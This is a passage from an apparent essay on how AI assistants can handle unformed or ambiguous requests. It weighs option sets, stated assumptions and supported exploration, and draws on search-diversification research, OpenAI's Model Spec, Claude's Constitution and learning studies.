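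Seeing several options may help people find a question to ask. *Conversational Browsing* (Vakulenko, Savenkov and de Rijke, 2020) describes the researchers' earlier chatbot, which searched for public datasets. Many users could not write a suitable query because they did not know how the repository was organised or what terms it used. The researchers then paired students in a laboratory and had one search the Austrian open data portal for the other. In one conversation, the student with access to the portal named broad categories, such as economics, education and sports. When asked what that meant, this student suggested birth rates, kindergarten locations and public transport. The other student picked birth rates, heard that the data covered where newborn children live and what names they get, and replied, "I'm curious about the names". Nothing in the exchange suggests that the second student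 arrived with a question about baby names, although a student in a laboratory may be easier to interest than someone with a real problem.

### How search engines cover several readings

Someone who types "flash" into a search engine may want the Adobe software, the adventure hero Flash Gordon or a village in Great Britain. Result diversification means choosing results that together cover several meanings of a query, instead of ranking each result only on its own. In *Diversifying Search Results*, Agrawal, Gollapudi and colleagues (2009) argue against dividing the places in proportion to demand. If 60 per cent of people mean the software, six of the first ten results would be about it, but the other five add little once the first has taken those people to the official site.

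Agrawal and colleagues instead choose the set that gives the average user the best chance of finding at least one useful result:

chance of success = Σ p(reading) × [1 − Π (1 − V)]

Here V is the chance that an item satisfies a user who has a given reading in mind. The product Π over all the items shown is the chance that they all fail that user. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one succeeds, and the sum Σ averages this chance over the readings, weighted by their probabilities.

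Suppose each guide has a 0.8 chance of satisfying the photographer if it matches what they meant, and no chance otherwise. If the photographer wants phone help, two phone guides both fail with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so offering both succeeds with overall probability 0.5 × 0.96 = 0.48. Offering a phone guide and a camera guide succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.64. Offering one guide for each of the three readings raises the probability to 0.80.

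Comparing every possible set soon becomes impractical, so Agrawal and colleagues build the set greedily, adding whichever item raises the total most at each step. After choosing the first phone guide, the algorithm cuts the weight of the phone reading from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, the probability that she wants help with her phone and the first guide didn't help. A second phone guide would therefore add only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08.

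| Step | Gain from a phone guide | Gain from a camera guide | Gain from a guide to local groups | Choice | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.16 | Phone | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.16 | Camera | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.048 | 0.16 | Groups | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.048 | 0.032 | Phone | 0.88 |

The method can leave out some readings. If the assistant knows little about her city, its guide to local groups may have only a 0.3 chance of satisfying her. That guide would then add 0.06 at the third step, which is less than a second phone guide would add.

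The greedy method can also miss the best set. Suppose two readings are equally likely. A general guide has a 0.8 chance of satisfying either, and two specialised guides are each certain to satisfy a different one. The greedy method takes the general guide first and ends up with a pair that scores 0.9, while the two specialised guides together would score 1. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the method finds the best set whenever each item can satisfy only one reading, as in the table. In other cases it reaches at least 63 per cent of the best possible score.

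The first test of the method reordered one search engine's top 50 results for about 900 queries. The new lists beat those of three commercial engines on measures that average a list's quality over the possible readings of a query, but the same estimated probabilities were used both to choose the results and to score them. In a second test, online workers chose the reading they most associated with each of 200 queries and judged the results against it. The new lists' top five results scored 0.869, a small gain over the search engine's 0.860. The workers disagreed about the reading for more than 70 per cent of the queries, so a single interpretation would often have suited only some of them.

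The assistant could instead ask the photographer which of the three readings she has in mind and then give her one guide. If every user can answer, this succeeds with probability 0.8, the same as showing all three guides. If 60 per cent of users cannot answer, the assistant has to give them the phone guide, and the overall probability drops to 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.56. Showing all three guides still succeeds with probability 0.8 if the users who cannot answer can recognise the right guide when they see it, and the case for options depends heavily on that condition.

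The formula suits an ambiguous request better than an unformed need. It counts a set as successful only if some item satisfies the user, so it ignores the value of a camera plan that she rejects but learns from. It also gives no extra credit when more than one item satisfies her. Agrawal and colleagues point out that someone looking for opinions on a product needs several results, and the same may be true of someone who is still choosing a hobby.

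### What to put in an option set

The assistant can offer options with the least effort by listing possible interpretations of the request, one line each. The list shows the photographer what her request could mean, and she may notice a possibility she had not considered. But a list this short is close to a closed question, and she has to imagine what each option would involve.

With contrasting full drafts, she doesn't have to imagine what each plan involves. The assistant could write out a month of each, so that she sees that one costs several hundred pounds and another takes up every Sunday morning. She learns the consequences of each choice, much as Petra did when she looked at her L shapes. But the assistant may learn less than it seems to, because if the drafts differ in cost, effort and company all at once, it can't tell from her choice which of these mattered. In a related method,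 example critiquing, the system suggests examples and uses the person's feedback to model their preferences (Aliannejadi, Gwizdka and Zamani, 2024, *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems*).

Online shops let customers narrow a list with filters, also called facets, such as clothing size. For cameras, the filters might be price, weight and whether the lens comes off. These show a beginner which differences matter, and the assistant can explain each one. But the filters only help if she wants a camera.

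An assistant can also suggest next questions, such as "What can my phone already do?" or "What happens at a photography group?" These show her what there is to ask, and she can follow one without committing to a plan. Aliannejadi and colleagues match such suggestions to Taylor's visceral need, and filters to his formalized need. They call their list speculative, but the match is sensible, since a filter only helps someone who knows what she is filtering. They also observe that assistants usually give a single answer where a search engine would offer a varied set of results.

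### The time it takes to read options

A user reading 240 words a minute needs about five minutes for three 400-word plans and less than two for one. Three plans may also overwhelm the user. Vakulenko and colleagues cite the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can hold about seven items in working memory, and later research that puts the limit nearer four. They acknowledge that critics object to a single number for all tasks and people. The limit matters less for text on a screen, which the user can reread, than for options that a voice assistant reads aloud.

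These are good reasons to keep option sets small, and the diversification formula gives a rough idea of how small. The photographer's first three guides add 0.40, 0.24 and 0.16 to the chance of success, and the fourth adds 0.08. If another guide is worth her time only when it adds at least 0.1, the assistant should stop at three. Agrawal and colleagues assume that people look at everything in the set, which is optimistic, but the greedy method also puts the most valuable items first, which helps people who stop early.

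The assistant can make the options even easier to take in by showing a sentence or two for each and expanding only the one the user picks. The student with access to the Austrian data did roughly this, going from broad categories to three examples and then to two. The content of the options probably matters as much as their number. Three cameras that differ in sensor size will overwhelm a beginner sooner than five ways of spending a Saturday, because she doesn't know how to compare the cameras.

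### Options that are too alike

Showing a user several options is useful only if the options differ, and language models tend to repeat themselves. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, with each model answering every request 50 times. It converted each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, then scored pairs of answers for similarity, with 1 as the maximum. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models wrote an identical motto for a social media page.

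Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues think these scores exaggerate the problem (*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, 2026). They reanalysed answers from 43 models in the original study and found that even different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically score 0.70 to 0.72 when they answer the same request. Between 20 and 32 per cent of such pairs score above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two or three times as often, so some of the convergence is real.

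Jiang and colleagues also did not measure how similar people's answers to the same requests would be. The train study suggests that people converge too. All nine designers thought of collecting newspapers separately from other litter, and all nine reported the idea as original. All 21 students given the same brief in an earlier study had also thought of it. Still, *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) cites research in which even leading models were substantially less diverse than humans.

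Most of these scores compare separate answers to the same request, but a set of options normally comes in a single reply, which seems to make the options more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5 per cent of the 750 replies compared time to a river. But 132 of the replies offered several metaphors instead of one, and 26 of the 37 different comparisons appeared only in those replies.

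*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that asking for all the answers in one prompt produced the most varied set. The researchers asked each model to list every answer it could think of, and repeated the request until they had 50 answers. Five commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave between 24 and 28 distinct answers out of 50. Each reply contained only about seven to nine answers, so many of the duplicates may have come from asking again. An assistant that needs three options would not have to ask again.

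Variety also helps little if the options are bad. In this comparison, a small open model gave the largest number of distinct answers, 42.6 out of 50, but its answers averaged only 3.0 for quality on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.7 for GPT-5.4.

Part of the cause may be how developers train models on people's preferences. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, found that the people who compare answers for this training systematically favour familiar text. Zhang and colleagues propose asking the model for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each. They report that this raised diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over a direct request.

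Rewording the request has a less certain effect. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. Among the answers they could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent, but the number of different ideas did not reliably rise. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026), which examines about 1.1 million poems from 16 open models, reports more encouraging results. The models often repeated themselves on common subjects but came close to human variety on especially unusual prompts, so the paper recommends asking explicitly for unique content.

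Other remedies require more than a new prompt. Liu and colleagues trained a program to choose among 18 models for each request, which raised their combined measure of variety and quality from 23.8 to 26.3 per cent of the maximum. Choosing the best model every time would have reached 33.0 per cent. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) adjusts a model's internal weights, and reduced repetition by 2.4 to 6.3 per cent on tasks with answers of a sentence or a paragraph. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models' answers vary more than the data they are meant to match, and that further training can bring a model closer to that data whether its answers vary too much or too little. Assistants that look up documents before they answer may need different methods, because *DIVERGE* (2026) reports unsatisfactory results when such systems are only given diversity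 prompts.

In the photographer example, offering similar options would undo much of the benefit. The formula assumes that the two phone guides fail independently. If the second only rewords the first, the pair's chance of success falls from 0.48 to 0.40. An assistant can guard against this by first listing possible readings of her message, then writing one option for each, instead of answering the same message three times. The options will then be only as varied as the list. If the three readings are that she wants a first camera, a better camera or a camera for travel, she will get three different shopping lists and never hear about the Sunday group.

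## The case for giving one answer and stating the assumption

An option set gives the photographer several plans to read, and at most one or two of them will help her. An assistant could instead pick the most likely interpretation of her request, answer it fully, and tell her what it assumed. It might begin, "I'm assuming you want better pictures from the phone you have. If you'd rather learn on a camera or meet people, I can change the plan." It would then give her a week of exercises to do with her phone.

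If the guess is right, as it would be half the time, she can start at once, and a question would only have delayed her. If it is wrong, she can reply "no, I want to meet people", and the assistant learns as much as it would have by asking. If she doesn't yet know what she wants, the exercises give her something definite to react to, as Petra's first drawing of her school did.

People also don't always answer an assistant's questions, as Google found in its second health study. Someone who ignores the photographer's first two sentences still gets a week of exercises.

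### OpenAI's guidance on guessing and asking

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, takes roughly this position. In the October 2025 version, the section on uncertainty, assumptions and clarifying questions says that an assistant rarely knows everything about a user's intent, values or context, so it has to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking.

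The assistant can ask for details immediately or after gathering information and sketching some plans. It can also state its assumptions, answer from an informed guess, act cautiously, or say what information would improve the answer, and it can combine any of these. Before asking the user anything, it should try to find the missing details in the conversation, the user's files or the web.

OpenAI wants the assistant to "take a stab" at the request and say what would help it do better, unless a wrong assumption would do too much harm or the task is too ambiguous or difficult. Trivial questions waste the user's time, so it may be better to make an assumption that the user can correct. Where possible, the assistant should ask and start work at the same time. For example, it could give the photographer her first phone exercise and ask in the same message what made her think of photography.

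Giving one answer and stating the assumption is a default, which users and developers can override even without an explicit instruction. The developer of a medical app could have the assistant ask far more questions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes such defaults as the assistant's "best guess" at how to behave when nobody has stated a preference.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The revision adds a subsection on using conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so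 the general approach to guessing probably survived, though the wording and examples from 2025 may not have.

The Spec states what OpenAI intends. It gives sensible reasons for attempting the request first, but those reasons are not evidence that users do better that way.

### When a question is worth its cost

We can turn the weighing of costs into a rule. Let L be the loss from a wrong answer, measured in minutes of the photographer's time. A guess that she wants phone help is wrong with probability 0.5, so it costs 0.5L on average. A question costs c, the time she spends reading it, thinking and replying. With probability u she cannot answer, and the assistant has to guess after all:

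cost of guessing = 0.5L

cost of asking = c + u × 0.5L

Asking is therefore better when

c < 0.5(1 − u)L

If every user can answer a question, it is worth asking when the burden of asking is less than 0.5L. If 60 per cent of users cannot answer, the burden must be less than 0.2L. Unlike expected information gain, this rule includes the harm a mistake would do to the user.

Suppose a question costs her one minute. The losses below are invented, and each follows from wrongly guessing that she wants better phone pictures.

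| What the assistant does | L (minutes) | Ask if c is below, when everyone can answer | Ask if c is below, when 60% cannot | Better choice when c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a guide that states its assumption in the first line | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Guess |
| Gives a reading list that she skims before rejecting it | 3 | 1.5 | 0.6 | Ask if everyone can answer, otherwise guess |
| Recommends clip-on phone lenses that she buys and sends back | 120 | 60 | 24 | Ask |
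| Acts as her agent and permanently deletes her blurred photos | 3,000 | 1,500 | 600 | Ask |

Guessing is clearly better than asking only when the user can reject a wrong answer about as quickly as she could reply to a question. Stating the assumption in the first line warns her that the answer may be wrong and helps her reject it quickly if it is.

For the agent, asking is better than guessing but still not good enough. If 60 per cent of users cannot answer and it then deletes the photos anyway, the expected loss is 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 3,000 = 901 minutes. The agent could instead move the blurred pictures to a separate folder, so that no picture of her nephew is lost. If she needs four minutes to put the pictures back, a guess takes two minutes of her time on average.

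OpenAI similarly tells agents to be cautious when the user's goals are unclear and to keep the expected irreversible harm low. In one example, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The preferred reply offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the promotions instead of deleting them. Microsoft's guideline for designers, *Scope services when in doubt*, applies the same reasoning to an assistant that places phone calls. Asking "Do you mean Bill G. or Bill C.?" can be less trouble than calling the wrong Bill.

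An agent can also present its assumptions for approval before it acts. Asked to book a business trip to London, OpenAI's model assistant proposes non-stop flights, three nights near Canary Wharf and a budget of $4,000, and waits for the user to agree. Checking a list like this takes less effort than answering a separate question about each item. But OpenAI warns that constant requests for confirmation could lead people to approve everything automatically. The user would then still be interrupted, and the assistant would learn nothing from the answer.

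The rule assumes that the photographer has one of the readings in mind. If her need is unformed, a wrong guess may still help her, because she could learn from trying the phone exercises that pictures aren't what she wants. That would lower L. But she might also follow the wrong plan for a long time without realising it, which would raise L greatly.

### The Valentine's card, Rochester and the Giants

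OpenAI illustrates its guidance with three short requests that call for different treatment. In the first, a user wants help writing a Valentine's Day card to their husband. The assistant should ask about the tone and any memories or qualities to mention, because a generic card would hardly help.

Another user asks for popular colleges in Rochester. The assistant should list colleges in Rochester, New York, and offer to help if the user meant a different Rochester. Asking whether they mean New York or Minnesota counts as a mistake.

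The last user asks who is on the Giants' roster. The assistant should ask whether they mean the San Francisco baseball team, the New York football team or the Yomiuri Giants in Japan, or give a comprehensive answer. If it remembers that the user is a San Francisco fan, it can give that team's roster. Giving the same roster without such context counts as a mistake.

The cost rule can explain why the assistant should treat Rochester and the Giants differently. Suppose that in both cases a wrong answer wastes one minute and picking from a short list takes a quarter of a minute. If 90 per cent of people who ask about Rochester mean the one in New York, guessing wastes 0.1 minutes on average, so the assistant should answer. If no team accounts for more than half of the questions about the Giants, guessing wastes at least 0.5 minutes on average, so the assistant should ask. If it remembers that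 the user follows San Francisco, that team becomes likely enough to make guessing the better choice.

The card fits less neatly, because a generic one takes only seconds to read and reject. But the assistant has almost no chance of guessing a couple's memories, and the user will have to supply them eventually, so asking adds little work. The assistant could also write a short draft with gaps for the memories, which would suggest a tone while asking for the rest. OpenAI does something similar elsewhere, when a user wants a tweet announcing 40 per cent off baked goods for Mother's Day and the assistant writes three drafts before asking about the brand. That request, unlike the one for a card, already contained the essential facts.

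One rule can therefore account for all three cases, but only with probabilities and judgments of how bad each outcome would be, which the Spec does not provide. Different values would justify different verdicts. The Giants example also leaves out an obvious reply, which is to give the San Francisco roster and add "tell me if you meant the football team". That would treat the Giants example like the Rochester one, and it might work well if the user could correct the assumption in seconds.

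OpenAI explains that the Spec offers considerations to weigh in grey areas rather than a single mechanical rule, and that its examples often sit near an important boundary. This is reasonable, but designers cannot work out an exact threshold from three examples. Mowshowitz criticises many of the examples added in 2026 because several considerations already point to the same answer, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

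The photographer would be a difficult case. As with the Giants, no reading of her message is much more likely than the rest combined, and as with the card, the missing information is personal. Unlike the people asking about the card, the colleges and the team, she might not be able to supply it right away. A different section of the Spec mentions users who feel uncertain about how to express their needs. There OpenAI wants the assistant to point out briefly when a conversation may be heading away from the user's broader goals. For the photographer, the assistant might add that she may not need to buy anything.

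### How much to read into a request

An assistant has to decide how far to go beyond the user's words before it commits to an answer. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models, tells Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of what people want, including their immediate desires, which it should interpret "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several, so giving only one could be too literal. Someone who wants their essay to flow better probably does not want its content changed. A committed answer can therefore contain several items if the user wanted a list.

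Claude should also consider final goals, the deeper reasons for a request. Someone who asks it to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but not necessarily fix them. Askell and colleagues add "background desiderata", the unstated standards an answer should meet, such as staying in the same programming language. People might not mention these even if asked to spell out their goals, so a sensible guess can work better than a question.

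The photographer's immediate desire is the name of something to get, and her final goal might be better pictures or more company. She probably also doesn't want to spend hundreds of pounds on a passing interest, though she hasn't said so. As with the bugs, the assistant could give her the phone exercises, which she can do now, and mention in one line that local groups go out on Sundays, which she can follow up or ignore.

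Askell and colleagues warn against making too many assumptions about what the user "really" wants. An assistant that answered "What should I get?" with advice about loneliness would be assuming a great deal from ten words. Taylor's librarians also looked for the need behind the first request, but they did it by asking, so the inquirer could stop them. When an assistant commits to an answer, the user can object only after she has read its guess about her private life. The case for asking instead gets stronger as the guess gets more personal.

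The constitution also tells Claude to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but it doesn't specify how evenly balanced the readings must be. If probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 count as genuine ambiguity, Anthropic's guidance favours asking the photographer a question, whereas OpenAI's default seems to favour attempting an answer and stating the assumption. The two may differ little in practice, since OpenAI makes an exception for requests that are too ambiguous. Askell and colleagues consider unhelpfulness a real drawback, though sometimes an acceptable one, so they don't treat holding back as automatically safe.

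### Making the assumption easy to correct

A stated assumption can replace a question only if the user notices it, understands it and can easily change it. The Rochester answer does this briefly. It names New York in its opening phrase, so someone who wanted Minnesota can stop reading there, and it ends by inviting a correction.

The photographer's version is two sentences with 23 words in total, which she can read in about six seconds at 240 words a minute. If a correction takes one minute and half of users need to make one, the average user spends 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6 minutes. Answering a question would take every user a minute, including those for whom the guess was right.

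The assistant should state its assumption in terms she knows. "I'm assuming you want an entry-level mirrorless camera" doesn't help, because she can't tell whether she does. "I'm assuming you'll mostly photograph your nephew indoors" is easy for her to check. The assistant should also leave out assumptions that don't affect the answer, since a list of ten would take longer to read than a question. OpenAI's rule of thumb is to express uncertainty when it would, or should, affect what the user does.

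On longer tasks, the assistant should state its assumptions before it does most of the work. In March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking, which can show a plan at the start so users can redirect it mid-response. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* present this as a way to reach the right result in fewer turns. If the photographer asked for a six-month course, she could object to the phone after reading a three-line plan instead of the whole course.

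Sometimes nobody is there to answer a question. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer asks the assistant to translate some Python code into JavaScript and return only the code. The assistant has to choose where the JavaScript will run, but asking could break any program that receives its output. It picks Node.js, a common environment for running JavaScript outside a browser, and states this choice in a comment at the top of the code.

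### When the user cannot tell that the answer is wrong

A committed answer is easy to correct only if the user realises it is wrong. Suppose the photographer wanted company. She might do the phone exercises for weeks, take much better pictures and still find her weekends unsatisfying. She might then decide that photography isn't for her without ever telling the assistant that it had misunderstood, and a developer who counted corrections and complaints would record a success.

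We can add this possibility to the cost rule. Let d be the chance that she notices a wrong assumption straight away and spends one minute correcting it. Otherwise she loses an evening of 120 minutes to the wrong guide:

L = d × 1 + (1 − d) × 120

| Chance that she notices | L (minutes) | Ask if c is below, when everyone can answer | Ask if c is below, when 60% cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
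| 90% | 12.9 | 6.5 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 60.5 | 30.3 | 12.1 |

If users have a one in ten chance of missing the mistake, L is almost thirteen times as large. A one-minute question is then better than a guess, even if 60 per cent of users cannot answer it. On these figures, this holds as long as users miss the mistake more than about 3 per cent of the time. The case for guessing first therefore depends on users reliably catching wrong guesses, and beginners are probably the least able to do so.

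OpenAI makes an exception for one such user, who sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The assistant should say that it can't make out the label and ask for the name of the medication. It should not guess that the pill looks like ibuprofen, because the user may believe it and a mistake could be dangerous. Asking works here because the user can presumably read the bottle. The photographer has nothing similar to read from, and she may be unable to answer a question for the same reason she can't spot a wrong answer, which is that she doesn't know enough about the subject.

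OpenAI also ranks possible answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. The ranking applies to uncertainty about what the user wants as well as about facts. A stated guess about the photographer is equally likely to be hedged and right, which is better than no answer, or hedged and wrong, which is worse. The assistant can't decide whether to guess from the ranking alone, because the ranking doesn't show how much worse a hedged wrong answer is. Guessing is worthwhile if a wrong answer wastes a minute of her time, but it may not be if it wastes months.

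When intent is unclear, OpenAI asks for "a robust answer or a safe guess", and a robust answer may suit the photographer better than a guess at the most likely reading. The assistant could tell her, "Before you buy anything, take your phone on a free photo walk this Sunday." She would practise with her phone, see what other people's cameras can do and have some company. If this suggestion falls a little short under every reading, with a loss of 0.2L, that is still less than the 0.5L loss from guessing that she wants phone help. She also doesn't have to spot a wrong assumption in the answer, because she can judge the walk by whether she enjoyed it and which part she liked.

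Not every request has an answer like this. Advice that suits every reading of a request can easily become too general to be useful, which was OpenAI's objection to the generic Valentine's card. The photo walk avoids this problem because it is a specific thing to do on a particular day and would take her only a morning.

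## The case for helping the user explore and learn

If the photographer goes on the Sunday walk, she will learn something she could not have told the assistant beforehand, perhaps that she enjoyed the conversation more than taking pictures. An assistant could help her learn more in the same way, by giving her things to read, compare and try, and letting her change the question as she goes. On this view, someone who cannot state a question lacks understanding of the field and of what she might want from it, and she gains that understanding by comparing sources and revising her question. An assistant that does the comparing for her and hands over a conclusion may keep her from gaining it.

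In the example of Bates's evolving search, the photographer found the walking groups only because she kept reading. If an assistant had answered "What should I get?" with one well-chosen camera, she would probably have stopped there. What she learns also helps her judge the next answer, so she is more likely to notice a wrong assumption before she wastes an evening on it.

### Uncertainty before a focus forms

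Much of the evidence for this view comes from the library researcher Carol Kuhlthau. Her *Inside the Search Process* (1991) divides researching a topic into six stages and describes how people usually feel in each.

| Stage | What the person does | Usual feeling | The photographer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Notices that she lacks knowledge | Uncertainty | Thinks photography might be good for her |
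| Selection | Picks a general topic | Brief optimism | Decides to read about starting out |
| Exploration | Reads around the topic | Confusion, frustration, doubt | Finds conflicting advice on phones, cameras and clubs |
| Formulation | Forms a focus | Clarity | Realises that she wants company outdoors |
| Collection | Gathers material on that focus | Growing confidence | Looks up groups near her |
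| Presentation | Finishes and uses what she found | Relief, with satisfaction or disappointment | Joins a group's next walk |

In Kuhlthau's account, a person's confidence often drops during exploration, because new information conflicts with what they already thought, and recovers once they form a focus. An assistant that took the photographer's confusion as a sign of failure and ended it with a recommendation would be stepping in just before she might have worked out what she wanted.

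Kuhlthau first followed 26 high-school seniors through two research papers, using journals, interviews and other records. Later studies returned to some of these students after college and surveyed 385 users of academic, public and school libraries at several points in their projects. This is far better evidence than Taylor had for his four levels. But many of these people had an assignment to hand in, whereas the photographer can give up when she gets confused. The studies also describe an order of events without showing that people need the confusion to find a focus, or that someone who got a good overview at the exploration stage would end up with a worse focus.

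### Shah and Bender on single answers

Chirag Shah and Emily Bender wrote *Situating Search* (2022) in response to a proposal by Google researchers to replace lists of search results with a language model that answers like an expert. They argue that people use search for more than answering clear questions, and that cutting users off from sources harms verification, information literacy and serendipity.

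When the photographer reads a camera recommendation on a shop's website, she can see who profits from it. After reading enough pages like this, she learns which kinds of site to trust, and she may come across a walking group she wasn't looking for. A generated paragraph that blends the shop's advice with a reviewer's gives her little chance of any of this. *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox* (Divekar, Guerra and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people using AI answer engines missed having a range of viewpoints and control over the process.

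The objection about hidden sources is weaker than it was in 2022, because assistants now often search the web and link to the pages they used. The objection about lost contact still applies, since a link only helps someone who opens it. But a list of results doesn't guarantee exploration either. One participant in Athukorala and colleagues' experiment kept reading the same documents because they couldn't come up with a better query.

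### What people learn from chatbots and from web search

The largest test of this argument is *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025), which reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes several of them. In the first, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden, read about it using either Google or ChatGPT, and then wrote the advice.

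Across the experiments, people who learned from AI summaries spent less time learning and reported learning fewer new things than those who used web links. They also put less thought into the advice they wrote and felt less ownership of it. The advice from people who used web links was longer and differed more from one person to the next. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), 1,501 evaluators who did not know where the advice came from found the AI-based advice less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

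ChatGPT and Google might have supplied different facts, so the second experiment gave all 1,979 participants the same material, either as a set of linked websites or as a summary. Another experiment compared ordinary Google results with Google's AI Overview for searches about a healthier lifestyle. People still reported shallower knowledge from summaries, even when these included live web links.

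Yun told New Mexico State University that traditional search "forces you to pose queries, compare sources and synthesize". In the second experiment, everyone could type only one query, so revising the question cannot explain the difference between the groups. Any gain for the people with links came from working through the pages, so the experiment supports only that half of the case for exploration.

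It is also unclear how much this would matter to a user. With two equal groups, a study of 1,104 people has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.17 standard deviations, and a study of 1,979 has the same chance of detecting about 0.13. Differences that small can be reliable but have little practical effect. Hedrih also points out that participants received the same pay however good their advice was, so they had little reason to read past a summary. However, the results held up in later experiments on topics that mattered to the participants personally.

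In *Search or Chat?*, Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026) expected to find the same disadvantage but did not. They randomly assigned each of 194 people either a search engine or a chatbot built on GPT-5 mini, along with one of four familiar debates, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Participants listed arguments for and against before and after using the tool, then explained their own position.

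| Measure (average) | Search engine | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| New arguments listed afterwards | 2.58 | 2.77 |
| Quality of reasoning (0 to 4) | 2.85 | 2.82 |
| How much they felt they had learned (1 to 5) | 3.88 | 3.85 |
| Time spent with the tool (seconds) | 329 | 479 |

Chance could easily produce the first three differences. But this experiment was much smaller, and the researchers had planned it to detect an effect of about half a standard deviation. The averages and their standard errors are consistent with chatbot users listing anywhere from 0.4 fewer new arguments to 0.8 more. Listing 0.4 fewer is a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations, so chatbot users could still have a small disadvantage of the kind that Melumad and Yun's samples could detect.

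The researchers also changed a measure after seeing the data. They had planned to subtract the number of arguments people listed before from the number they listed after, but most people didn't repeat their earlier arguments, so the researchers counted new ones instead. That change seems sensible. A bigger problem for our purposes is that most people already know the arguments about school uniforms, whereas the photographer knows almost nothing about photography.

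Differences in time spent may help explain why the two sets of results differ. Chatbot users spent 46 per cent longer than search users in Yu and Karatoprak Ersen's work, but less time than search users in Melumad and Yun's. Perhaps what people learn depends more on how long they work at it than on the tool, though this is a guess, since neither team controlled the time.

Divekar and colleagues had 20 university students learn how the internet works and how the power grid works, one with ChatGPT and the other with Google, spending up to ten minutes on each. Two science teachers then graded the students' essays on seven criteria without knowing which tool had been used. Only accuracy differed, at 4.08 out of 5 with ChatGPT and 3.60 with Google. That gap may be due to chance, because the combined test of all seven grades was not significant. Students could use their notes while writing, so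 the grades partly reflect what they had noted down.

The students' messages to ChatGPT averaged 10.5 words, compared with 5.3 for their Google queries. They asked ChatGPT to elaborate or keep things simple, and referred back to its earlier answers. Chat seems to get people to reveal more about what they are missing, and an assistant could use that to help someone with an unformed need explore.

Studies in education are more favourable to language models. *The calculator analogy* reports that four large meta-analyses from 2025 link their use to moderate or large gains in achievement. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* pools 12 trials of personalised learning aids, with 955 participants, and finds an average gain in knowledge of 0.53 standard deviations. It rates the certainty of this evidence as very low, and a new trial could plausibly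 show anything from a loss of 0.81 to a gain of 1.88.

These trials compare learning aids with a control group, not with web search, so they don't contradict Melumad and Yun. They do suggest that any harm comes from how people use the model. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, people who wrote essays with a language model felt little ownership of them and had trouble quoting what they had written minutes earlier. A tutor built on the same model could ask the student to do the writing.

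### Assistants built for exploring

To support exploration, an assistant first has to decide what to show someone who has no question. Schneider, Afzal and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Conversational Search Behavior For Domain Exploration*, put students in pairs for 26 chat sessions of 15 minutes. One student had a spreadsheet on a subject such as nutrition or nature parks, and the other, who had never seen it, could explore it only by asking questions. The explorers usually asked what the data was about and what it covered before asking for counts or rankings. Afterwards, they said they wanted a short introduction at the start and suggestions for questions.

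The student with the spreadsheet rarely suggested a direction, but explorers accepted such suggestions about six times as often as they rejected them, perhaps partly out of politeness. Still, the photographer would probably get more help from a short overview of how beginners take up photography, what it costs and who they do it with than from an invitation to ask anything she likes.

*Navigating the Unknown* (Peng, Qin and colleagues, 2024) describes CARE, the Collaborative Assistant for Personalized Exploration, which keeps the user's needs in view while she works them out. One panel holds the chat, another a list of needs and a third the current plan. Several copies of GPT-4o with different jobs look for missing needs, order the questions from simple to detailed, and write the plan once they have enough information. The user can edit the list directly, and each part of the plan carries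 the number of the need it serves. If the photographer deleted "wants to buy a camera", CARE would write a new plan.

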